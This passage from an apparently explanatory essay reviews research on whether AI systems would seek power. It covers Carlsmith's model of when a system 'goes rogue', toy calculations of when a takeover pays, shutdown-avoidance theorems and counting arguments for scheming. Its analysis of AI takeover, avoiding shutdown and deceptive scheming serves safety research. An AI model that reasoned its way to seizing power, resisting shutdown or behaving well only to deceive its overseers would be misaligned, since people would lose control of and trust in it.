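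A complete ranking, which covers every pair of options, must place Remove at least as high as Boost or Boost at least as high as Remove. Either way, under one of these distributions, random agents are much more likely to choose the option that the ranking doesn't favour. So no complete ranking meets even Tarsney's weak grade.

Tarsney considers a natural measure of power that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability that the agent could give each set, and averages the results. With four outcomes there are 16 such sets, and the average is 31/48 for both Remove and Boost. The two options are therefore equally powerful by this measure, although almost every easily pleased agent chooses Remove.

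Turner's POWER gives every state a number, but only once we choose a distribution over goals. Remove has more POWER if the distribution is of easily pleased agents, and Boost has more if it is of agents who are hard to please. Under Gallow's conditions, the two options tie exactly, because reflecting the agent's values around the average reverses its preference here too. So an observer can predict more by assuming more about the agent's goals, but must then defend those assumptions.

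Even a little knowledge of how strongly the agent feels about different outcomes may be enough to rank its options by power. The observer only needs to know whether the agent likes most outcomes or very few, not which ones it likes. Tarsney adds that an agent that finds nearly all outcomes about equally good will want control over the few exceptions, while one that divides outcomes into a good half and a bad half will mainly want to get an outcome in the good half.

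### When total control is within reach

Different goals call for different kinds of partial control, but no expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goals, can do better than having *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the four-outcome example, absolute power gives all three agents an expected utility of 1. Real agents will never have absolute power, but Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

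This depends on the agent's alternatives. Suppose it can give any outcome a 99% probability, with the remaining 1% split equally among the other three. An agent that likes one outcome then has an expected utility of 0.99, compared with 0.5 from Boost. But an agent that likes three gets about 0.997, slightly less than the 1 it gets from Remove, so it turns down almost complete control to avoid a small chance of failure. Tarsney allows for such cases, since he expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large.

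In a world of many agents with comparable abilities, nobody can get close to absolute power. Trying to gain power is usually risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Each option then offers some things that the others lack, as Remove and Boost do, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively little help in predicting what agents will choose. Such a world could still be dangerous, because its agents might come into conflict for reasons that depend on their particular goals.

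*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) gives a related reason why the balance of power matters. Countries with conflicting goals don't inevitably destroy one another, partly because each is deterred by the serious damage the other can do, but people may be unable to deter AI systems vastly more powerful than they are.

Cappelen and colleagues cite both Gallow and Tarsney and consider the strength of convergence arguments unsettled. They suggest strengthening these arguments by assuming more about an AI system's environment. For example, people might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their work, and frustrate most of their goals. Seeking power or self-preservation would then be more likely to lead to catastrophe. This fits Tarsney's analysis, because an agent with poor prospects has more to gain from near-absolute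 power. But the suggestion replaces an assumption about goals with one about how people will treat AI systems, which needs its own evidence. It also wouldn't help with choices like the one between Remove and Boost, where we know exactly what each option offers.

Predicting what an agent will choose also requires knowing how it represents its environment. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) argues that convergence arguments often assume that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will represent the world much as people do. Tarsney's relations compare the lotteries that options lead to, but an agent chooses according to the lotteries it believes they lead to. If the agent sees no connection between controlling a power station and the outcomes it cares about, an observer can correctly rank that option as more powerful and still wrongly predict that the agent will take it.

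### The size of the tilt

Except where interiority makes the choice certain, Tarsney doesn't say how much more likely a random agent is to choose the more powerful option. Calculating that requires a particular distribution of values. In the permuted-interiority example, at least two thirds of random agents choose the strong position under every distribution without ties. If the values of the three rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, exactly 75% do.

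An option can meet Tarsney's strict grade even if the agent is barely more likely to choose it than an alternative. Suppose a robot chooses between two doors, one leading to 999 rooms and the other to the same 999 plus one more. The extra room is its favourite one time in a thousand, and otherwise it picks a door at random, so it takes the second door 50.05% of the time. If there are instead nine doors to the 999 rooms and one door to all 1,000, the robot takes the door to all 1,000 only 10.09% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. An option can therefore meet the strict grade against every alternative and fall far short of strong convergence when all the alternatives are available together. Interiority doesn't have this problem, because an option that is certain to beat each alternative is certain to beat them all.

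Tarsney thinks precise figures are in one sense unimportant, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". That is reasonable if the agent would tend to seize power from people, but his theorems don't establish that figure. They apply to any two positions that differ in power, including a hall with one door and a hall with two. In a choice between two options, 50% is also what we would expect if power had no influence. He says it would be most useful to know how likely agents are to seek power when they have little chance of success and failure would be very bad for them.

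Tarsney also leaves open what happens if agents care about their own actions as well as the results. An agent might dislike seeking power so much that it refuses even when power would help it, so no goal could be convergent in his absolute sense. He suggests that the weaker grades of convergence might still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent's preferences should think it as likely to enjoy seeking power as to dislike it.

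The tilt toward seeking power could become much smaller, though. Suppose the robot that can get a better arm values its preferred state of the cup at 1 and the other state at 0. The arm raises its chance of success by ten percentage points, so the arm is worth 0.1. Now suppose the robot also values the act of seeking power in itself, and this value is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The probability that it gets the arm falls from 100% to 55%. The range is symmetric only because the observer doesn't know whether the robot likes or dislikes seeking power. If developers successfully train a system to dislike it, the remaining tilt could disappear or reverse.

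## When is power worth its cost to the agent?

An agent that would gladly accept power as a gift may still not seek it, and a dislike of seeking power is only one possible reason. In Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire, the time required and the chance of failure put him off. In Thorstad's example, he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes bends these scruples, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

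### A model of the choice to try

A simple model illustrates when an agent would try to seize power. The agent can make an attempt, which succeeds with probability p, or pursue its goal by ordinary means. Success is worth 1 to the agent, failure is worth 0, and not trying is worth q, which measures how well the agent can achieve its goal by ordinary means. The expected utility of trying is p, so the agent tries only if p is greater than q.

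An observer who doesn't know the agent's goal doesn't know q either. Suppose that, across goals, q is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The share of agents that try then equals p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, so 10% try when p is 0.1 and 90% try when p is 0.9. In both cases every agent would find power useful, because success is worth more to it than q. But with two options the chance baseline is 50%, so convergence is strong when p is 0.9 and absent when p is 0.1.

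The figures change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Failure is worth −1 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Half of the goals need no extra power | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| Power pays off only after ten steps | 3% | 17% | 31% |
| Ordinary means achieve at most a fifth as much as power | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Failure might be worth −1 if it led people to delete the agent and undo its work. Goals that need no extra power are *satiable*. For example, an agent that wants one cup of coffee, and is sure to get it, has nothing to gain from more power. The fourth row represents a short horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, success ten steps away is worth only about 0.35. The last row represents open-ended goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible. For agents with these goals, q is never more than 0.2, and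 even a risky attempt can be worthwhile.

The same arithmetic applies to Tarsney's strongest result. He notes that any agent with preferences will accept a small enough risk to reach a position that extends its options in every direction. In the earlier example, a better arm raised a robot's chance of getting a cup into the state it wanted from 60% to 70%, so every robot that cared about the cup took the arm. Suppose that reaching for the arm might break the robot and leave the cup in the state it doesn't want. If the risk is one in seven, the robot's chance of success is 6/7 × 0.7 = 0.6, the same as without the arm. Every robot therefore still reaches for the arm when the risk is lower than that, and every robot refuses when it is higher. Adding a large enough risk can turn absolute convergence on an option into unanimous refusal.

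### Carlsmith's account of incentives

In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI system would "go rogue", meaning seek power in problematic ways that people did not intend. The system must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must consider plans that involve going rogue. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into more computers, even if they would be useful.

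Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet these conditions, or come close, because a good artificial assistant or employee would meet them. He finds the systems' time horizon harder to judge. Many tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about an unlimited future, but growing a company over five years requires some patience. A system might also acquire long-term concerns by accident, for instance if it took "harmlessness" to include preventing harm in the distant future.

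Even then, going rogue has to be the better choice overall. Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI risk, himself included, have often been too vague about this. He compares the system's best rogue option with its best alternative, and identifies four attitudes that matter besides the probability of success:

- *Satisfaction* (S): how good the best alternative is for the system.
- *Ambition* (A): how much the system values the power it would gain.
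- *Inhibition* (I): how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power.
- *Failure aversion* (F): how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith gives no formula and doesn't assume that the system strictly maximises expected utility. A system that does will go rogue if p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F is greater than S. In the basic model above, A is 1, I and F are 0, and S is q. The usefulness claim is only that A is greater than S.

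In his own example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose she values that life at 1, her present job at 0.6 and failure at 0. The theft is then worth 0.5 to her, so she keeps her job. If the chance of success were 70%, the theft would be worth 0.7 and she would steal the money. But if her dislike of lying and stealing reduces the value of success from 1 to 0.8, a theft with a 70% chance of success is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, and she keeps her job.

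People can influence every term. Better security lowers p, giving a system more of what it wants from its ordinary work raises S, and training might strengthen its inhibitions. Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which changes what a system can do, from *motivation control*, which changes what it wants. Societies use both to prevent crime, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

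Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds two cases in which power is less attractive than it first appears. In the first, you might be happy to receive a flourishing kingdom as a gift, but if you could take it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, you would be left with a wasteland. In the second, you want to spend the week with your family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let you check and recheck the paperclip, but would require a month away from home. You could easily prefer to stay with your family and be slightly less sure that you had made the paperclip, even if you had no moral objection to taking over.

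### Does greater capability make power cheap?

According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk avoid most of these complications by assuming an AI system that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Then p is close to 1, so failure aversion hardly matters. With so many routes, the system can probably find one that its inhibitions allow, so I is close to 0. The only remaining condition is that A is greater than S, which is already part of the usefulness claim. For such a system, the step from "power would be useful" to "the system will seek power" is nearly valid.

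Bostrom gave the example of an AI system that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to make sure it has succeeded. If the system is already 99.9% sure of its paperclip, a takeover is worthwhile only if it is more than 99.9% reliable and has almost no other downside. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* treats the silliness of the example as a sign of how "free" Bostrom imagines a takeover to be.

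Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent system would have such an advantage, especially if AI capabilities rose very fast. He doesn't think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist and people could use them to restrain the new one. If several systems had to cooperate to take over, each might receive a smaller share of the power, which would lower A. But he expects that powerful AI systems will eventually be able to disempower humanity, whether alone, together or by going rogue separately, unless people succeed in restricting what these systems can do.

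Gallow has heard a broader claim in conversation, that the costs of acquiring resources, technology and so on fall as intelligence rises, so a superintelligence would be willing to accept them. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that a superintelligence's costs will be low is assuming something about its desires. If intelligence can be combined with almost any desires, as the orthogonality thesis says, that assumption is unjustified.

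This reply is right about some costs but not others. A more capable agent is less likely to fail, so its expected cost of failure, (1 − p) × F, is smaller however strongly it dislikes failure. It may also gain power sooner. But inhibition and satisfaction depend on what the agent wants. An agent that hates deceiving people won't hate it less because it is good at it. Capability can also raise S, since a very capable agent may achieve much of its goal by ordinary means. In the basic model, suppose capability raises p to 0.9 but also makes q equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1. Then only half of agents try to seize power, even though attempts usually succeed.

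Having many routes to power could weaken an agent's inhibitions even if its desires are random. Suppose its dislike of each route is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Its dislike of the route it minds least then averages 0.5 with one route, 0.1 with nine and 0.01 with 99. But extra routes have this effect only if the agent objects to each route separately. If it objects to people losing control of their future, it objects to every route that ends there, however many there are. Carlsmith makes a related point in a note, that developers with real control over a system's inhibitions might block most routes with rules against manipulation, hacking and takeover itself.

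### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Even an agent that finds some power worth its cost may not want much of it. As Thorstad argues, predicting catastrophe requires *catastrophic pursuit*, meaning that the agent seeks enough power to permanently disempower humanity if it succeeds. Hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because they expect to fail, but Thorstad thinks most people also find ruling the world unappealing.

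Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of achieving its goal. It can certainly get a second server, which would raise the chance to 60%. It could instead try to take over the world, which would guarantee its goal if it succeeded and ruin its chances if it failed. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success, the system gets the server, which is a way of seeking power but not a catastrophic one. If a takeover has a 90% chance of success, the system attempts it. But if the system also counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 0.4, a successful takeover is worth 0.6 instead of 1. The attempt is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, less than the 0.6 it expects with the server, so it gets the server. Showing that a system will seek catastrophic power is harder than showing that it will seek some power, because extreme power has to be better for the system than every smaller amount, as well as better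 than none.

Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that could remove this restraint. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent considers human disempowerment much less bad than it should. If the system in the example counted it as a loss of 0.1, a takeover would be worth 0.81. In *rapid swamping*, the agent values some other goal so highly that feasible progress towards it outweighs the harm. If controlling the world were worth 10 to the system, a loss of 0.4 would make almost no difference. Milder misalignment needn't have either effect. For example, caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea doesn't by itself give a system a reason to disempower anyone.

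Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection from Rory Svarc, who argues that AI systems might want power, but not strongly enough to seek humanity's extinction. A country can seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

Cappelen and his co-authors are sympathetic to this, but they respond by pointing to the hostile conditions described earlier. They divide the question into three parts: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. In the server example, suppose people refuse the server and keep interfering, which reduces the system's chance of achieving its goal to 20%. A takeover worth 0.54 is then the better choice, even though the system still counts human disempowerment as a loss of 0.4. Modest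 concern for people may therefore not restrain an agent that has little to lose. They don't claim that this outcome is likely, and their argument requires only that these possibilities lower the probability of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

### What does power promote a goal better than?

The server example also shows that whether extreme power is worth pursuing depends heavily on what we compare it with. The philosopher Sharadin makes this the centre of his objection to Bostrom in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He starts from the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. On this view, Bostrom's argument depends on the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and we can't assess that premise without saying what "promotes"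 means.

A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. We then have to say what it makes the goal more likely *than*. Sharadin considers three baselines and finds a counterexample to each, all involving an academic called Artie:

- *Doing nothing.* Artie will get a job at Princeton only by doing nothing. Doing nothing clearly promotes getting the job, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does.
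- *Not performing the action.* Artie can get the job by emailing either the department chair or the dean, and will email the dean if he doesn't email the chair. Emailing the chair guarantees the job, but doesn't make it more likely than not emailing the chair would.
- *The probability just before the action.* Artie will probably publish regularly, so his chance of tenure is about 91%. Publishing sporadically would give him a 75% chance, compared with 0.1% for never publishing. Yet on this baseline, publishing sporadically works against tenure.

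Sharadin solves this by making promotion *contrastive*, so an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

Whether a reason to do something is dangerous depends on the alternatives. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by eating people than by eating poison. He therefore has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, but this should worry us only if we expect those to be his only choices. Similarly, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. That is dangerous only if the agent has to choose between the two, and Sharadin suggests we could avoid this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. A reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in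 many more situations, but he argues that many goals don't provide one. If Brett wants to buy a stick of gum, for example, he is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need a baseline, because it compares all its options. Sharadin's argument does change what evidence a prediction needs. Examples in which power is better than no power can't support the prediction that an agent will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, since it will usually have moderate options too. Sharadin also suspects that reasons to seek extreme resources are usually very weak, and even a real one might be outweighed by stronger reasons against it.

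His claim about moderate resources is easier to dispute. Someone with a million dollars could have another shop deliver gum if the first had run out, so extra resources might slightly raise the chance of success. The example is convincing largely because *acquiring* a million dollars would take time and might fail, while the customer wants the gum now. An agent that could get extreme resources without effort, delay or risk might do so for a tiny gain. A basic income also wouldn't satisfy an agent with an open-ended goal, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible. The argument is therefore strongest against predictions about agents for which extreme power is hard to get, or whose goals need little of it.

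### When one agent's power reduces another's

An agent that seeks a great deal of power threatens people's power only if its power conflicts with theirs. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively and without cost, then what counts as power depends on those ends. In that case, we have no general reason to think that an AI system's power and humanity's are *zero-sum*, meaning that one loses whatever the other gains.

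Tarsney illustrates this with a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would defer. Each can bring about any outcome with certainty, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power at once. He adds that when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, because I can get the outcome I want only if you can't prevent it. He leaves open when this makes disempowering others a convergent goal.

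The friends can all have absolute power because Tarsney's definition takes everyone else's behaviour as given. Suppose we instead measure power by what an agent can guarantee *whatever the others do*. If one friend can make mushrooms at least 99% likely against any opposition, no other friend can guarantee more than a 1% chance of a pizza without mushrooms. Power in this sense is always rivalrous over a single outcome, but two agents can each control what they care about if one cares only about the pizza and the other only about the film afterwards.

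In simulations that followed Turner's work, Edouard Harris and his collaborators extended the measure POWER from one agent to two, one standing for a human and the other for a dominant AI system, and placed them on grids of cells. Even when the agents' final goals were unrelated, they tended on average to compete for positions that were useful for pursuing those goals. Barring them from occupying the same cell strengthened this effect. Earlier runs with a single agent suggested a possible explanation. For a short-sighted agent, high POWER was spread over many local junctions, but for a patient one it was concentrated in a few central cells, which would leave two patient agents fewer good positions to share.

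These results support the idea that agents can conflict over means even when their ends don't conflict. How far the results apply to people and AI systems depends on how scarce useful positions are. The small grid and the rule against sharing cells both make them scarcer.

An AI system can also take power from one person by giving it to another. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that, in small simulated worlds, an AI assistant that tried to increase one person's *empowerment* could significantly reduce another's. Empowerment is a measure of how much control someone has over their environment. Such an assistant seeks no power for itself, so we can't judge its effect on people's power by how much power it seeks.

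Rivalry with people can make seeking power either more or less worthwhile for an agent. If people can block what the agent wants, it has more to gain from taking their power away. But people who stand to lose power will resist, which makes the attempt less likely to succeed and the consequences of failure worse. If people are willing to accommodate the agent's wishes, it may do better to ask them for what it wants.

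## Do counts of possible goals predict what trained AI systems want?

Whether the benefits of power outweigh the drawbacks for an AI system depends on the system's goals, which are not random. Developers train the system, usually to do something they consider useful. Writers on AI risk still often apply results about random goals to trained systems. They reason that most possible goals give a system reason to seek power, so the goals that training produces probably will too.

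A forum post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), sets out the general form of this reasoning. If we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we are much more likely to get an X. In the post's example, a superintelligent system will have goals drawn from a vast space of possible goals, only a tiny part of which is compatible with our survival.

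Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, objected to inferences of this kind in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Most possible designs of a thing may be bad even though the one people build is not. For example, nearly every way of bolting a thousand steel beams together would make a bridge that falls down. Engineers don't pick a design at random, so we can learn almost nothing about the bridge they will build from the number of bad designs.

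The comparison is less comforting for AI than for bridges, because an engineer can read a bridge's design before anyone drives over it, while the developers of a neural network never write its goals down. They adjust billions of numbers until the network behaves well in training, and several different goals might produce the same good behaviour. Garfinkel's objection still rightly shifts the dispute to which of these goals the training process favours.

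### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad makes a related objection to the power-seeking theorems, which count the ways of permuting an agent's values. He calls facts about permuted values *motivationally inert*, meaning that they play no part in the agent's decisions. In one of his examples, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it shuts itself down. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of another state usually produces an agent that stays on, but the original agent acts only on the values it has.

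The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. We might then say that it was lucky to get values that favour shutdown, and that slightly different training would have produced an agent that resists shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to read the theorems, but he doubts the claim about luck. In his example, he values helping an old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different parents and genes he might have had these values the other way round, and perhaps some people do. But he denies that he could *easily* have had the reversed values, because the way he learned his values made them unlikely. He expects the same of a superintelligent system with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data.

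The first half of this is hard to dispute. Permuting a list of values is a mathematical operation, not a model of how an agent comes to have values. The second half is a prediction about training, which an analogy with a decently brought-up person can't establish. To settle whether a trained system could easily have had other goals, we need an account of how training selects among possible goals.

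### A theorem about trained agents

Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that already act perfectly, and left extending them to systems that learn for later work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempted this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a reinforcement learning agent has a goal after training, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used.

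Their central idea is the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's action was the best one in each state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin that always lies at the end of the level. Wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end both fit its behaviour, so both goals are in the set. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training feedback was correct.

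Krakovna and Kramar then assume that training picks one goal from the set uniformly at random. After training, the agent enters a state it has never visited. One of its actions is certain to shut it down. The others lead to different states, some of which are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them or stay there.

The proof swaps rewards, as Turner's did. The agent receives the reward for shutdown once, but receives a recurrent state's reward at every visit. If the agent prefers to shut down even though it could collect more than one visit's worth of reward from the recurrent state, after discounting for delay, then shutdown must have the higher reward. Swapping the two rewards gives the recurrent state the higher one, which the agent can collect more than once, so it stays on. If there are n recurrent states like this, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts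 that don't. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Suppose someone moves the trained coffee robot to an unfamiliar building with nine rooms where it could stay for good. It can reach four of them by its third step and the other five by its eleventh. With a discount rate of γ, staying in a near room is worth γ²/(1 − γ) visits, which exceeds one if γ is above about 0.62. Staying in a far room is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) visits, which exceeds one if γ is above about 0.84. So if γ is 0.7, only the four near rooms count, and at least 80% of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. If γ is 0.9, all nine rooms count, and at least 90% do.

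The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. Rewards must never be negative. If every state had a negative reward, the agent would do better to shut down and receive one negative reward than to keep running and receive more.

The proof also requires each swap to produce another goal that is compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar infer this because the agent never visited the swapped states, but the inference is safe only if the new states were also out of reach during training. Suppose the robot could have walked out of its training building into the new one, but never did. Any goal that put a very high reward on one of the new rooms would have made leaving the best choice, so that goal doesn't fit what the robot did.

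The result depends on the assumption of a uniform draw. Since the new situation shares no states with training, the agent's training behaviour puts no limits on how its goal rates the new states. Something else about the training process might still make some ratings more likely than others, but assuming a uniform draw rules this out. The robot's goals in the new building are therefore as random as if nobody had trained it. The theorem shows that Turner's result returns if training leaves a system's goals random wherever it hasn't been tested. It gives no reason to think that training does so, which is the point Thorstad contests. Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions they hope others will investigate.

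Turner himself thinks the assumption is false of real networks. He cites a network trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese that always lay within a small area at the top right. The training-compatible set includes goals such as running to the bottom left whenever the cheese is outside that area. Very few goals in the set would make the mouse head for the top right or look for cheese in new mazes, yet the trained network tended to do both. Krakovna agreed that the set doesn't predict how a network will generalise, but replied that power-seeking might still be predictable, because power would help with most of the goals the network might have learned. She added that the result was about standard reinforcement learning and wasn't meant for language models.

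Her answer would work if most of the *likely* goals favoured power. But a mouse that wants cheese or the top-right corner has little use for power in a maze, and we can't tell from a count of all the compatible goals whether the same is true of the goals a more capable system would learn.

### Counting with weights

Suppose that 100 goals are compatible with a system's training, and 90 of them favour seeking power. If training is equally likely to produce each of the 100, the probability that the system will favour seeking power is 90%. If training is instead 99 times as likely to produce each of the other ten goals as each of the 90, the probability is 90/(90 + 10 × 99), or about 8%.

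| What training favours | Probability of a power-seeking goal |
|---|---|
| Each power-seeking goal is 9 times as likely as each other goal | 99% |
| All goals are equally likely | 90% |
| Each other goal is 9 times as likely | 50% |
| Each other goal is 99 times as likely | 8% |

A defender of counting can reasonably reply that the count may still be informative even if training heavily favours some goals. If training always produces the same one of the 100 goals, but we have no idea which, we should still be 90% confident that it is one of the 90. A strong bias changes the estimate only if we have reason to think the bias is related to power-seeking.

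For trained systems we do have such reasons, but they conflict. Developers try to reinforce harmless conduct and penalise attempts to grab resources or escape control, which should favour the ten. They also reward systems for finishing hard tasks, which may favour goals that power would serve. The balance between these pressures depends on the training, and the 90 to 10 count matters little once either pressure is strong. Even a count of 999 to 1 would be cancelled by a bias of 999, and evidence from machine learning suggests that the biases of ordinary training can be far larger.

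### Schemers and overfitters

The best-known dispute about counting goals concerns *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith considered two versions of a counting argument for expecting it. According to the strict version, a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because it will see that behaving well for now is the way to achieve it. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

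Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls the hazy version. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have some further account of why training wouldn't select one. He admits that this is "not especially principled", and its conclusion is weaker than the strict version's, since a possibility can deserve substantial weight and still be less likely than not. In the report, he estimated about a 25% probability of scheming for goal-directed systems trained with ordinary methods and sophisticated enough to scheme.

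*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks both versions with a parody that wrongly predicts overfitting. A network *overfits* when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. Networks that generalise must compute fairly specific functions, whereas networks that overfit can do almost anything on examples they haven't seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one. Many statisticians once expected networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples to overfit, but in practice such networks usually generalise.

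Their main example is a network trained on 992 problems to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways of assigning a sum to every pair. About 10^430,096,561 of these assignments get all the training problems right, but the share of those that get even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary high-precision software to calculate. The network still learned to add. Networks with more capacity can represent more of the assignments that fail outside the training problems, but they usually generalise better than smaller ones.

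Networks can fit their training data without generalising. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on a test where guessing would score 50%. Networks trained normally on the same data scored 98.5% on the test, even though many poisoned networks lay close to the path that training took. *Stochastic gradient descent*, the standard procedure for repeatedly adjusting a network's numbers to reduce its errors, evidently works very differently from picking at random among the functions that fit the data.

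This is strong evidence against the uniform draw, and it counts against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption as much as against the strict counting argument. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because Belrose and Pope's networks generalised only to new examples of the same task. A capable schemer would also do well on new examples of its tasks, since failing them would spoil its plan. It would behave differently from an honest system only when it had a real opportunity to gain power, and accuracy on held-out sums doesn't show what a system would do then.

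Belrose and Pope also dispute that an AI system has a goal in the sense that counting requires. The counting argument is most natural if a mind consists of a general engine for achieving goals and a separate slot that could hold any goal. They expect training to produce no such slot, because keeping an engine ready for every possible goal takes a lot of resources, and a network does better by specialising in what its training rewards. On their view, saying that a system has a goal only summarises patterns in its behaviour, and we should predict its goals by looking at the behaviour in its training data.

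They add that even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it as a schemer would. Imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. If the language model supplies more and more plans, the software will pick ones that fool the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever, rather than start blackmailing the administrators into cancelling all surgery. This is a fair warning against treating any internal score as an ambition, but the system in the example only picks from a list by a crude score. The example is weaker evidence about a system that models its own situation and plans over months, which is the kind Carlsmith had in mind.

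### What should we count instead?

Several people who replied to Belrose and Pope agree that counting functions is a mistake and say that nobody should have been doing it. Turner's essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) repeats the overfitting parody, and a commenter on it notes that the writers usually associated with counting arguments, such as the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, don't endorse counting functions. Hubinger counts *parameterisations*, the settings of a network's adjustable numbers. Many different settings can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have many more settings than complicated ones. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalise, but most of the settings that perform well in training could still produce schemers.

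This fixes the argument's logic but leaves it without evidence. There are clearly more ways to overfit than to add correctly, but nobody knows how many settings of a future network's billions of parameters would make it a schemer. Turner responds that researchers who understood networks well enough to make that count could also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalise.

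A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay tries to avoid the detailed count by arguing that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. According to the commenter, a design that specifies helpfulness takes longer to describe than one that leaves the goal blank. Whatever random material fills the blank becomes the system's goal, and almost all the possibilities are goals other than helpfulness. On this view every goal is compatible with training, since a capable enough system would do well in training whatever it wanted. The commenter concedes that this gives negligible evidence about systems that can't already plan this way.

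Another commenter doubts that counting adds anything once we weight possible goals by their simplicity. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 60%, because the tosses make some guesses far more probable than others. A critic of this view answers that we multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities. That is correct, but it makes a "counting argument" the same as ordinary reasoning about probability, and all the disagreement is then about the probabilities.

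Another reply is that researchers spent years finding methods that prevent overfitting, so their success doesn't show that it was foolish to expect overfitting beforehand, and perhaps nobody has yet found the equivalent methods for scheming. This reply has some merit, though it also implies that scheming would be an engineering problem with possible solutions. The CoinRun agent is an encouraging example. A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* points out that researchers got it to pursue the coin by moving the coin in only a couple of per cent of the training levels. The network learned the intended goal even though an astronomical number of stranger goals would also have fitted the training data.

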